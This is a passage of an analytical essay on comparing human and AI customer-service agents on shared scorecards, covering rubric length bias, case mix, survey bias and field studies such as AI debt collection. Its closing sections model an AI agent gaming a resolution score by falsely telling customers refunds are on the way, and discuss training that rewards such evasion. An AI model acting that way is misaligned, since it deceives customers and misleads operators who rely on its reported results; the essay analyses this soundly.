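| Objection handling | Behind, especially with the difficult customers |
| Closing | Behind with the difficult customers |

The diligence argument predicts this pattern. When a salesperson gives a polished introduction and explains the product clearly, it normally suggests that they can also deal with an objection. The AI agent did both but failed to deal with objections.

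The study is small, however. Kaewtawee and colleagues don't give the number of calls, but if they recorded one pair for each scenario, there were only six. Their charts average the scores over groups of criteria, so readers can't compare the 22 individual criteria. The error bars show disagreement among the seven evaluators, not how much an agent varies from call to call, and three scripted customers are probably too few to measure that variation. It is also unclear how well the blinding worked, because the first version of the AI agent sometimes said things like "Point number two" aloud when list formatting in its instructions carried over into its speech.

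The AI agent's instructions stressed politeness so heavily that it kept letting customers take over the conversation, where a human agent would have steered them back. The same few sentences of instructions produced both its high mark for courtesy and its low mark for sales drive. The team toned down the politeness, made booking an installation the explicit goal, and trained the model on 50 product questions and a dozen well-handled objections. Scores for objection handling and sales drive rose by roughly 20%, although the AI agent stayed slightly behind the human with the hardest customer.

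Other evaluations also find AI agents weaker on outcomes than on manner, though they don't include human agents for comparison. In *Testing the Testers* (2025), ten people each rated the same 60 simulated calls with an AI voice agent. They rated the agent positively 95% of the time on avoiding repetition, but only 76.7% of the time on reaching the expected outcome.

The staff scorecard may not include the criterion that best separates good AI agents from bad ones. In *PatientAgentBench*, Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as assistants to simulated patients in 1,200 scenarios. The models differed most on triage, which means judging how urgently a patient needs care, with pass rates from 32% to 88%. Agents often handled an administrative request without asking about symptoms. The researchers give the example of an agent that books an appointment flawlessly and earns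 full marks for procedure without finding out that the patient needs help sooner.

### Doctors and models on one rubric

The best-known comparison of people and AI on a shared rubric comes from medicine. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, each with grading criteria written by doctors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, it has 48,000 grading points, and OpenAI's own GPT-4.1 does the grading. In tests with models from September 2024, doctors could improve the models' answers by editing them, but doctors who wrote their own answers unaided scored lowest. By April 2025, OpenAI's newer models were outscoring the doctors without help.

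Nobody has settled how much of that result came from the length of the answers. This kind of rubric adds up points for what an answer includes, so a longer answer has more chances to score. OpenAI didn't introduce a correction for length until April 2026, in the successor, HealthBench Professional, so the 2025 comparison remains uncorrected.

Later experiments make it likely that length had some effect. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to the same 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters to 1,900, and both models' scores rose with length, although their medical ability had not changed.

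The correction subtracts points in proportion to the excess length:

adjusted score = s − c(ℓ − 2,000)

The unadjusted score s runs from 0 to 1, and ℓ is the length in characters. For HealthBench Professional, c is 0.0000294, which takes off about 1.5 points out of 100 for every extra 500 characters. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a rate nearly three times as high for HealthBench Hard, a difficult part of the original test, and the correction reverses a ranking there. The medical model KMed-31B wrote about 4,100 characters per answer and GPT-5.6-sol about 1,700. After the correction, KMed-31B trailed by 25 to 41. Undoing the correction using those lengths puts KMed-31B ahead by roughly 42 to 39.

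Length itself may not raise an answer's score. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared six sets of answers, three averaging around 230 characters and three around 520. Within a single question, longer answers scored higher, with rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, but the average scores of the short and long sets were almost identical, at 0.875 and 0.868. Graders probably reward the number of criteria an answer covers, and a given writer usually needs more words to cover more of them. *MDIA* (2026) fits this explanation. It describes a medical system whose answers to HealthBench Professional averaged 0.47 when they were under 2,000 characters and 0.68 when they were between 2,000 and 3,000, because the shorter ones left out items on the rubric.

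A doctor's brief answer can lose points because it omits something the patient needed, which should be penalised, or because it omits something unnecessary that the rubric happened to list. Correcting scores for length doesn't distinguish between these cases.

On HealthBench Professional, models still outscored doctors after the correction for length. OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026), a summary for clinicians, explains that the doctors answered questions in their own specialties with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that the doctors scored 43.7, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, and the same model scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT set up for clinicians. So extra length, under the penalty OpenAI chose, does not explain the newer result.

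The results are less even when broken down by task. In writing and documentation, the doctors scored 32.1, the plain GPT-5.4 scored 34.6, and the clinicians' version scored 64.1. Changing the set-up around the model added 29.5 points, while the plain model and the doctors differed by only 2.5. OpenMFM reports a statistical tie between the clinicians' version and the doctors on difficult cases from ordinary clinical use, as opposed to cases doctors had devised to trip the models up.

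In *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six senior specialists and an AI system answer the same 144 patient questions. The specialists then rated the AI's answers and each other's, without labels showing the source. The AI averaged 4.37 out of 5 and the specialists 3.58. The AI's answers were nearly three times as long, at 211 words against 73, even though the specialists had been advised to write 150 to 250. Word count was not significantly related to overall quality once the analysis accounted for the source.

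Empathy was the exception. Among the specialists' answers, each extra 100 words went with an empathy rating about 0.24 points lower, while the AI's answers showed no clear relationship between length and empathy. This doesn't prove that the empathy scale lacks invariance, since longer answers from busy specialists may really have been colder. But a rule of thumb learned from people, such as "long replies are cold", would mislead a reviewer scoring the AI.

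The AI's widest lead was on empathy, at 1.06 points, and it led by 0.56 on clinical accuracy. Because it was ahead on both, the pattern is milder than in the invented scorecard, where the AI agent was worse on substance. Raters flagged a serious safety concern in 3 of the 432 ratings on each side, even though the AI's average scores were higher. They also identified the source correctly in 81% of their ratings, so removing the labels did little to hide the source.

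A rubric may measure style when graders can see only the text. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, had a language model grade 1,155 human reviews of scientific papers and 101 AI-written ones for quality of reasoning. The AI reviews scored 0.65 points higher on a five-point scale. Length and conference explained 74% of that gap, leaving 0.17 points. The standard deviation was around 0.5 for human scores and 0.12 for AI scores, so the score did little to separate one AI review from another. The grader had not seen the papers, and the AI reviews came from a public showcase that may have been hand-picked.

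Chen and colleagues then gave the grader 35 pairs of AI-written reviews of similar length and style. One review in each pair focused on a serious weakness in the paper and the other on trivial requests. The grader scored the first one higher in 33 pairs. A rubric can evidently measure substance when the writing styles are similar, but people and AI agents generally write differently.

An additive rubric gives its highest scores to an agent that mentions everything. A 2026 paper in *Science* reported that an AI model scored 89% on a set of patient-management cases, while doctors scored 34%. The physician-blogger allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that the rubric gave points for each suitable test listed and mostly didn't deduct points for unsuitable ones. The gap was much smaller in the *Science* paper's one direct comparison,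 which used real emergency patients. When patients arrived, the model put the right diagnosis first 67% of the time, compared with 55% and 50% for two doctors. By admission, when all three had more information, the model's 82% was not significantly different from the better doctor's 79%.

Contact-centre scorecards usually add up points in the same way. An AI agent that recites every condition of a refund, asks twice whether there is anything else and summarises the call will earn marks for completeness and closing. A human agent who answers in one correct sentence may lose some of those marks, even if the customer preferred the shorter answer.

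### One fault, many customers

A shared rubric deducts the same number of points for an error whether an AI agent or a person makes it, but the error can imply very different things about the calls nobody reviewed. Suppose an AI agent handles 10,000 calls a month and answers every question about gift card refunds incorrectly. If one call in 200 includes that question, about 50 customers a month get the wrong answer.

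If the centre reviews a random sample of 200 calls, the chance that it contains none of the 50 is

(1 − 1/200)^200 ≈ 0.37

or 37%. The chance of finding two or more, which might lead a reviewer to suspect a pattern, is only about 26%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the centre would need to review around 600 calls. The average score would give no warning either. If each wrong answer costs all 20 points for correct information, the fault lowers the monthly average by a tenth of a point.

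The sampling arithmetic would be the same for 50 wrong answers spread across a human workforce, but the errors would come about differently. Suppose 100 people share the 10,000 calls equally and one of them has misunderstood the gift-card rule. That person takes 100 calls a month and gets the question about once every two months. For 50 customers to get the wrong answer, the whole workforce would have to share the misunderstanding, which is unlikely unless the training material is wrong. A single mistake in a person's sample may be a slip, but one in an AI agent's sample is more likely to mean there are others like it, so a reviewer should search for every similar call.

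This bears on whether to treat a model as an individual or as a population, a question Sühr and colleagues leave open. The AI agent in the example does about as much work as a hundred employees, but its mistakes are correlated more like those of a single employee.

Defenders of AI agents, including Intercom, can reply that the repair works on the same scale, because correcting one article about gift cards corrects every later answer. Amity's experience supports this, since one round of changes improved the weak scores by a fifth. Over a year, a centre that finds faults quickly could do less damage with an AI agent than with human agents who keep forgetting the rule.

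The benefit depends on finding the fault, though, and the repair doesn't help customers who have already had the wrong answer. At 10,000 calls a month, a fault found after a week has affected about 12 people, and one that lasts half a year has affected 300. Reviewing every conversation, as Kaizo recommends, shortens the delay only if the grader has the real refund policy. Without it, the grader could pass all 50 of the calls affected each month. A repair can also introduce a new fault, because any change to the instructions affects every call. At Amity, a few sentences urging politeness weakened the AI agent's selling. A person's March score is a fair guide to April, but an AI agent's may describe a version that is no longer in use.

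### If only the outcome matters

Many managers will find all this irrelevant. A customer who wants a refund cares whether it arrives and whether the conversation was pleasant, not whether the politeness took any effort. On this view, the AI agent in the invented example deserves its 19 points for courtesy because customers received that level of courtesy.

Sühr and colleagues distinguish reflective measurement models, in which a hidden quality produces the scores, from formative ones, in which quality is a weighted combination of the parts. If full notes are a sign of a careful agent, that line of the scorecard is reflective and has to work the same way for people and software. The line is formative if the notes are valuable because the next colleague will read them, and then it doesn't matter who wrote them. A company that treats its whole scorecard as formative can say that a score of 87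 is better than 82, as long as reviewers give the same marks for the same behaviour and the weights match what the company and its customers value.

The argument gives a sound reason to score courtesy, but managers also use scores to make predictions. If a centre moves its AI agent from questions about opening hours to billing disputes because the agent scored 87, it is assuming that the score predicts how well the agent will handle disputes. The ten points for greetings don't help predict that, even if callers enjoyed them.

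Customers' behaviour also suggests that they care about more than the outcome. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers on its shopping platform Taobao. Some workers, chosen at random, supervised an AI agent that handled standard enquiries, and they took over when it ran into trouble. The others handled every chat themselves. The AI agent made chats shorter and had little effect on how many customers came back about the same problem within a week, but ratings for the enquiries it was allowed to handle fell substantially. If customers had been judging the outcome alone, ratings should have changed about as little as repeat contacts did. However, only 17% of all chats received a rating, and today's AI agents are much better than a system from 2024.

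The value of courtesy seems to depend partly on who the customer believes is being courteous. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* reports a study in which online participants rated replies to patients' questions, some written by doctors and some by a chatbot. Participants found the chatbot's replies more empathic overall, but they gave higher empathy ratings to replies they believed a doctor had written, whatever the true source. The highest ratings went to chatbot replies labelled as a doctor's. A reviewer who gives an AI agent full marks for empathy based on a transcript may therefore be overestimating the words' value to a customer who knew that software wrote them.

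## Comparing scores when people and machines serve different customers

Companies tend to give AI agents the routine requests and leave the harder ones to staff. This difference in case mix, the proportions of easy and hard contacts an agent handles, can make a comparison of their scores misleading even when a scorecard line measures the same thing for both.

### How the better agents can score lower

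Suppose a centre receives 2,000 contacts in a week, half easy and half hard. An AI agent takes most of the easy ones, and staff take most of the hard ones.

| | AI agent | Human agents |
|---|---|---|
| Easy contacts solved | 720 of 800 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Hard contacts solved | 80 of 200 (40%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| **All contacts solved** | **800 of 1,000 (80%)** | **670 of 1,000 (67%)** |

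The staff solve a larger share of both kinds, but the AI agent's overall rate is 13 points higher. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens because the overall rate R is a weighted average:

R = w × p(easy) + (1 − w) × p(hard)

Here w is the share of contacts that are easy, and each p is the share of easy or hard contacts that the agent solves. Because w is 0.8 for the AI agent and 0.2 for the staff, the AI agent's overall rate mostly reflects how it does on easy contacts, while the staff's mostly reflects how they do on hard ones. A fair comparison uses the same w for both. When w is 0.5, which is the centre's own mix, the AI agent's rate is 65% and the staff's is 77.5%.

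The size of the staff's lead depends on the mix of easy and hard contacts. The staff would lead 88% to 80% if both groups handled the AI agent's contacts, and 67% to 50% if both handled the staff's. A manager considering giving the AI agent more hard contacts should therefore compare the two groups on the mix the agent would have after the change.

Scores can also change when nobody is working any better or worse. If the AI agent passes 100 of its hard contacts to the staff, its resolution rate rises from 80% to 84.4% and theirs falls from 67% to 66.4%. The transfer is still a good decision, because people are better at the hard contacts and the centre as a whole solves 74.5% of contacts instead of 73.5%.

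This correction requires the centre to know which contacts were hard. Sorting them by topic helps, but contacts on the same topic can still vary a lot in difficulty. If the AI agent tries every lost-card query first and passes on those it can't finish, the queries that reach people will be harder than average even though they carry the same label. The most reliable solution is to assign contacts at random to people or the AI agent before either has worked on them.

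### Nubank's five services

Gupta and colleagues give Nubank's transactional Net Promoter Scores (tNPS) for five services. All the figures below are in percentage points.

| Service | AI agent's tNPS minus human experts' | AI agent's tNPS gain in testing | Change in self-service rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card management | −1.1 | +38.3 | +4.8 |
| Product explanations | −6.2 | +12.3 | −1.5 |
| Credit limits | −7.1 | +4.5 | +7.5 |
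| Card delivery | −10 | +37 | +29 |
| Debt management | −23.6 | +40 | +2.9 |

A gap of 10 points would arise if ten in every hundred customers gave a 7 or 8 instead of a 9 or 10, or if five in every hundred gave a 6 or less instead of a 9 or 10.

The gains in the last two columns come from A/B tests, in which the bank ran different automated systems at the same time and compared the results. For card delivery, the baseline agent was weak and could only look up help articles or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could track a delivery and reissue a card themselves.

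The comparison with human experts is less reliable because their customers almost certainly weren't comparable to the AI agent's. Nubank's AI agent hands a conversation to a person when the request falls outside its routines, it can't retrieve the data it needs, or it has low confidence in its answer. Later versions of the card-delivery agent also detected frustrated customers and handed them over. The experts therefore received customers the AI agent had failed to help, some of them already annoyed.

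That probably lowers the experts' scores, in which case the AI agents would be further behind on a like-for-like comparison. But the bias could instead raise the experts' scores, since a customer who has finally reached a person may be grateful enough to give a 10. The A/B tests can't show which is true, because they compared automated systems with each other.

Gupta and colleagues point out that a company can usually raise its overall tNPS by accepting a lower self-service rate. For example, it can send hard cases and frustrated customers straight to people and leave the AI agent with the easier ones. Nubank's gains don't seem to have come mainly from this, because the self-service rate rose in four of the five services. Gupta and colleagues attribute the small fall in the fifth to temporary failures in requests to the language model. An AI agent could still handle more customers itself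 while passing on more of the angry ones, so tNPS and the self-service rate together don't fully describe the case mix.

### Debt collection in China

*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and two colleagues, 2025) studied a large Chinese online lender that phones customers who miss a payment. The study had better data for comparing people and software because the lender had assigned some borrowers to callers by a fixed rule and others at random. It measured the money repaid as a share of the amount overdue, with later repayments discounted at 24% a year. A gap of 9 points therefore means that the AI callers brought in about 9 yuan less per 100 yuan overdue, after discounting.

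The fixed rule assigned callers by the size of the debt. AI callers permanently handled nearly all debts with 300 yuan (about $42) or less outstanding, and human callers took over larger debts by the sixth day after the due date. A borrower who owes 299 yuan is much like one who owes 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at the threshold is probably due to the callers. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

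On the first day of calls, borrowers just below the threshold had repaid 4 points less than those just above it. The gap reached 9 points after about a month and was still around 5 after a year. The 4-point gap understates the AI callers' disadvantage, because about 80% of the debts just above the threshold also started with an AI caller.

The gap also varied with the borrower's credit score. For high scorers it eventually shrank to about 2 points, while for low scorers it kept growing for the first month and stayed larger. Choi and colleagues suggest that high scorers mostly needed a reminder, which software can give, and that low scorers needed persuading. An AI caller's results would therefore look much better at a lender with more creditworthy customers.

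The lender ran a randomised experiment on larger debts. Each month it took a random 10% of them and split them in half. Human callers handled one half from the start, and AI callers handled the other half until the fifth day, when people took over. Choi and colleagues restricted their analysis to borrowers who were late for the second time, because the lender kept most borrowers with the same kind of caller afterwards.

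The group that started with AI callers was 9 points behind on the first day of calls and 12 points behind by the fifth day. After people took over, the gap fell to 2 points by day 10 and 0.8 points by day 30. A year later it was still 0.7 points. Four days of AI calls cost the lender about 1% of what it would otherwise have collected.

The borrowers who started with AI callers were also more likely to miss later payments. Among borrowers called only by people, 60% missed the next monthly payment. The rate was 2.3 percentage points higher among those who started with AI callers, and the difference was still 1.3 points for the twelfth payment.

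Any weak start might cause lasting damage, so Choi and colleagues looked at two other kinds. Borrowers first called on a weekend repaid 1.5 points less that day, and those assigned to inexperienced staff repaid 1.1 points less. Both gaps disappeared within days, which suggests that the lasting damage has something to do with the AI callers. But Choi and colleagues concede that even the inexperienced staff were far more effective than the software, so a person as bad at the job as the AI caller might have done the same harm.

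### What happened on the calls

To find out why the AI callers collected less, Choi and colleagues compared the first call that each borrower answered on the first day. The AI calls lasted 28 seconds on average, and the human calls lasted 47. After adjusting for the time of day, the gap was 31 seconds. Borrowers were about as likely to hang up on a person as on an AI caller in the first ten seconds, so the difference doesn't come from people hanging up as soon as they heard a synthetic voice.

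The AI callers were 21 percentage points less likely than human callers to get a promise to pay. Borrowers also broke more of their promises to the AI callers. By the end of the day, those who had promised a human caller were 20 percentage points more likely to have paid. Choi and colleagues think a promise to a machine may carry less moral weight.

However, human and AI callers didn't count promises in quite the same way. An AI caller recorded a promise only if the borrower agreed to pay that day, while a human caller could also count a promise to pay the next day. Human callers had a reason to be careful, since the lender docked them 300 yuan for each false record and their pay averaged about 5,000 yuan a month. The AI callers probably recorded about 4 points too many, judging by 200 transcripts that a research assistant checked. Same-day repayment avoids these problems, and it was 18 points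 lower after an AI call than after a human one.

Some of the humans' lead came from persistence and pressure. They called each borrower about 29% more often on the first day. Until April 2022, they were also much more likely to phone the borrower's emergency contacts, typically parents and colleagues, by the fourth day. The lender then barred both human and AI callers from phoning these contacts before the fifth day. After the change, the AI callers' deficit through the fourth day fell from 13.3 points to 9.4, so most of the gap remained. But repayment measures what the lender wants, and borrowers would probably not describe calls to their parents about the debt as better service.

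The lender upgraded its AI callers five times during the study. The September 2021 version collected 3 points more over the first five days than the April version. But the people who took over from the newer version collected about 1.9 points less on the sixth day than those who took over from the older one. (The paper's introduction puts this drop at 3 points.) The newer version had already collected from more of the willing borrowers, leaving a harder group for the staff. By the end of the sixth day, the total collected was not significantly higher with the newer version. A manager looking only at the human callers' results would have seen them get worse, which could put pressure on staff who were doing nothing differently.

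### Which measures would have caught the loss

A contact centre that judged these callers by its usual measures might have concluded that the software was the better choice.

| Measure | AI callers compared with human callers | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Handle time | 28 seconds against 47 on the first answered call | Favours AI |
| Containment | More than 95% of the small debts never reached a human caller | Favours AI |
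| Labour cost per call | Close to zero | Favours AI |
| Early hang-ups | About as common | No difference |
| Promises to pay | 21 points fewer | Reveals the loss |
| Repayment on the day of the call | 18 points lower | Reveals the loss |
| Repayment by day 30, with people taking over on day 6 | 0.8 points lower | Nearly hides the loss |
| Next twelve monthly payments | Borrowers 1 to 2 points more likely to miss each one | Reveals lasting harm |

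The AI callers would probably have done well on an ordinary scorecard too, because they followed a script, confirmed the borrower's name and stated the amount overdue.

The AI callers' lower cost may have made up for their weaker results on small debts. After Choi and colleagues subtracted human callers' salaries, the difference on debts of around 300 yuan was no longer statistically significant after about eight months. For larger debts, weighted by the amount overdue, the AI callers were still about 0.4 points behind after a year. These calculations leave out the cost of hiring and managing more than 2,000 human callers and of developing the software.

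### Experiments with newer AI agents

The lender introduced AI callers in 2018, and the study covers versions from 2021 and 2022. Borrowers could easily tell that the voice was artificial, and the software sorted every reply into one of seven categories. If a borrower shouted or complained, it couldn't classify the response and moved to end the call. Today's voice agents use large language models, and debt collectors have adopted them widely. One start-up, Altur, places more than 2.5 million debt calls a month with AI agents, according to Futurism. Today's agents can handle far more than seven kinds of reply, so the size of the gaps that Choi and colleagues found is a poor guide to a 2026 system.

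In August 2024, Alibaba tested an AI agent built on a large language model. The company labelled every chat in both groups of workers as suitable or unsuitable for AI, so Wang and colleagues could compare the same kind of chat with and without the agent. This avoided much of the case-mix problem. On suitable chats, the average length fell by 16.8% and customers' ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale.

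The averages hide large differences. Wang and colleagues grouped the AI agent's chats by how they ended and matched each chat with a similar one that a person had handled alone.

| How the chat ended | Share of AI agent's chats | Length | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent finished it alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower | No significant change |
| Software handed over a problem beyond the AI agent | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No significant change | No significant change |
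| Software handed over a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower | 6 points higher |
| Human supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower | 3.2 points lower (weak evidence) |

If a dashboard credits each rating to whoever closed the chat, the frustrated customers' ratings count against the staff, even though those customers became frustrated while talking to the AI agent. The staff share some of the blame, since they replied more slowly and sent fewer messages in these chats than after other handovers. The comparison may also be unfair to the AI agent, because some of these customers might have been unhappy with anybody, and matching on the details of a chat can't fully identify them in advance.

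Staff who worked alongside the AI agent also got slightly higher ratings, by 0.09 points, on the chats they handled entirely themselves. Wang and colleagues think that handing over some routine work let staff pay more attention to the rest. Only 5.8% of chats were suitable for the AI agent, so this small improvement applied to far more customers than the fall in ratings did. Across all chats, ratings didn't change significantly. A score for the AI agent alone would leave out its effect on the other 94% of chats.

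#### Job interviews by voice

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a job interview experiment whose results favoured AI. It was run with a recruitment company that was hiring customer service staff in the Philippines. The company randomly assigned some applicants to a human recruiter and others to a voice agent built on a large language model, which said at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and made the hiring decision.

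Of the applicants assigned to a human interviewer, 8.70% received a job offer, compared with 9.73% of those assigned to the AI agent, a relative increase of 12%. Applicants in the AI group were also 18% more likely to start a job and 17% more likely to stay in one for at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted the opposite. In a revision, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that people hired after AI interviews were no less productive than those hired after human interviews.

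Applicants gave almost identical Net Promoter Scores after human and AI interviews, although they found the AI interviews less natural. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of AI interviews had technical problems. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI hiring tools, reports that the direct comparison covered 53,660 applicants, but that they all came from one provider, one labour market and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company after the study ended.

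The experiment also shows how self-selection changes a case mix. A third group of applicants could choose their interviewer, and the 78% who chose the AI agent had lower scores on language and analytical tests than those who chose a person. Comparing the two interviewers using only this group would therefore probably make the AI agent look worse than it did under random assignment. Customers who choose a chatbot also differ from those who choose the phone, though not necessarily in the same way. According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, offering the choice also puts less experienced applicants at a disadvantage in hiring.

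#### Why the results differ

The AI agent probably did well at interviews and badly at debt collection partly because the interviews used better technology, but the tasks also differ. Applicants want the job, so they have good reason to cooperate, whereas a debt collector is asking for money from people who may not have it. An interviewer has to cover the right topics and ask sensible follow-up questions, and Jabarian and Henkel attribute much of the AI agent's advantage to doing this more consistently than a large group of recruiters.

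Contact centres do both kinds of work. Taking the details of an insurance claim is closer to the interview, while persuading a customer to accept a repayment plan is closer to debt collection. Nubank's largest deficit was in debt management, which fits this distinction, but the evidence is weak because the customers served by people and by AI weren't comparable.

Newer models may also have become better at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI model changed participants' views on British policy questions by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did. But agreeing with a policy doesn't require spending money, as paying a debt does. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that context explains much of the variation in whether models or people are more persuasive. A centre therefore can't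 assume that a result from one kind of conversation applies to another.

Some impressive results for AI agents come from studies that didn't compare them with human agents. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment with 44,614 online shoppers who asked a question before buying. It compared a chatbot with an automatic message that customer service was unavailable, and *Selling in the Wild* (2026) gives the increase in sales as 16.3%. In *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) found that complaints fell at a telecoms company after a voice system replaced its old phone menu. Both results are good reasons to install the software where the alternative is a menu or nothing, but they don't show whether it does better than staff.

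### Who answers the survey

Even with identical customers, survey scores can differ because different people choose to respond. Suppose an AI agent and a human team each serve 1,000 customers and satisfy 700 of them. If 20% of the human team's satisfied customers and 20% of its dissatisfied customers respond, the team scores 70%. Suppose the AI agent's dissatisfied customers respond at the same rate, but only 10% of its satisfied customers do, perhaps because they got a quick answer and closed the window. The AI agent then receives 70 good ratings and 60 bad ones, for a score of 54%.

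The bias can also favour the AI agent. A customer who gives up halfway through an automated conversation may never see the survey, which removes some of the worst experiences from the average. Wang and colleagues found that Alibaba's response rate, though low, was similar in both groups of workers and stayed stable during the experiment. This is reassuring, but similar rates don't prove that the same kinds of customers answered, because one group's respondents could still include a higher proportion of angry people.

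### What customers expect of a machine

Customers can behave differently, and rate empathy differently, when they know they are talking to software. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which AI callers offered borrowers a loan renewal. The AI callers sold as well as proficient staff, but their success rate fell by 80% when they began the call by disclosing that they were AI. Customers who heard the disclosure also rated the callers as less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

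For *AI in Debt Collection*, Goetze, Clajus and Stricker (2026) had 3,514 people in Europe read a phone conversation about an unpaid bill. Half read a version with a human assistant, and half read a version with an AI assistant. In both, the customer owed the same amount and agreed to the same instalment plan. Participants then rated the conversation from 1 to 5.

| Rating | Human assistant | AI assistant |
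|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 4.33 | 4.24 |
| Empathy | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Trust in the information | 4.23 | 4.23 |
| Efficiency | 4.28 | 4.37 |
| Feeling judged (lower is better) | 2.40 | 2.09 |

The result of a comparison would therefore depend on the survey question, since human staff scored slightly higher on empathy and the AI agent scored higher on efficiency. The largest difference was that participants felt less judged by the AI assistant, so a customer with an embarrassing problem may prefer software. The differences are small, though, and the participants were reading about somebody else's debt. The human script also included a longer wait and more pauses, which could account for some of the difference in efficiency. Two of the three researchers work for PAIR Finance, a debt-collection company.

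Many customers come to an AI agent with low expectations. Tangermann (2026), in *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI*, reports a poll of 1,001 American adults in which only 13.6% trusted AI with a complex request and more than half admitted trying to get around a chatbot. Parloa, which sells AI agents, commissioned the poll. IT之家's *研究发现：AI客服“更像人”未必带来更佳体验* (2026) describes a survey of 1,031 Australians in which 78% had used automated customer service but only 39% were satisfied with it. Customers who expect a machine to fail might be pleasantly surprised when it works, or might decide after one misunderstanding that it never will.

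Reactions also depend on the channel. In experiments described in the same Chinese article, people who had experienced a service failure felt more relief after typing to a chatbot than after speaking to a voice bot, perhaps because typing gave them time to calm down. When a company compares its phone staff with a text chatbot, some of the difference in scores may therefore come from the channel.

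Access to a person may affect an AI agent's satisfaction scores as much as anything the agent does. *Yapay zekâ müşteri hizmetlerinde sınıfta kaldı* (Oral, 2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 87% of customers wanted a human agent, and their acceptance of AI depended mainly on being able to reach one directly when necessary. Two companies could therefore use the same AI agent with the same instructions and get different satisfaction scores because only one makes its staff easy to reach.

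## What each target rewards in a person and in an AI agent

A score becomes a target as well as a measurement once pay, a vendor's invoice or the next software update depends on it. People and AI agents may find different ways to hit that target, including some that don't help the customer.

### A small model of a score

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure well. Their leading example is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills tested. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can work better than rewarding only what is measurable. The case for rewarding one task weakens as the other tasks competing for the worker's attention become harder to measure.

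Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that base pay on a measure that differs from what the employer wants. These contracts generally produce the wrong behaviour, even in a worker who doesn't mind risk, and the size of the loss depends on how the measure relates to the employer's objective.

A simplified version shows why the same score can affect a person and an AI agent differently. Suppose an agent can do two things, in amounts a₁ and a₂. Each unit adds s to the score, and the cost to the agent rises with the square of the amount. The agent chooses the amounts that maximise

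s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ − ½(c₁a₁² + c₂a₂²)

One more unit of an action adds s to the score and c × a to the cost, so the agent stops when the two are equal, at a = s/c. If each unit is worth v to the customer, the total value is

v₁s₁/c₁ + v₂s₂/c₂

The first action is to solve the customer's problem, with v, s and c all equal to 1. The second is to end the call evasively, for example by saying that a refund is on its way when nobody has ordered one. This harms the customer, so v is −1, but the system records the problem as solved, so s is 1. Suppose that c for evasion is 4 for a person and only 1 for an AI agent.

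| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of problem-solving | 1 | 1 |
| Amount of evasion | 0.25 | 1 |
| Score | 1.25 | 2 |
| Value to customers | 0.75 | 0 |

The AI agent scores higher than the person but has zero value to customers. Doubling the reward for the score would double the person's value to 1.5 but leave the AI agent's at zero, because its evasion would grow as fast as its problem-solving. If reviewers catch half of the evasive endings, so that each earns 0.5 on average, the AI agent's value rises by 0.5 and the person's by only 0.125.

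These numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a tradeoff that matters for people. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly assume that the burden on a worker depends on total effort, so attention given to one task leaves less for another. In this model, evasion takes nothing away from problem-solving.

### What cost means for software

A person who puts a customer off with an excuse may feel bad about it, has to listen to the customer's reply and could lose the job. An AI agent has no job to lose, and what makes it less likely to evade customers depends on how the company produced it.

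Some developers train a model on the score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process. The model writes responses, the developer rates them using several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated kinds of response more likely. If an evasive ending earns the same rating as a solution, training encourages both. Training is less likely to encourage evasion if evasive responses lose points on another signal, such as accuracy, or if the model produces them too rarely for training to reinforce.

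A company can also write instructions for a model that somebody else trained. If the instructions tell the agent to avoid transfers, how readily it deceives customers to do so depends on how strongly its earlier training discourages misleading people. Or the company can test ten versions and keep the one with the best resolution rate. That version may be one that gives confident wrong answers, after which customers leave, even if it isn't trying to cheat.

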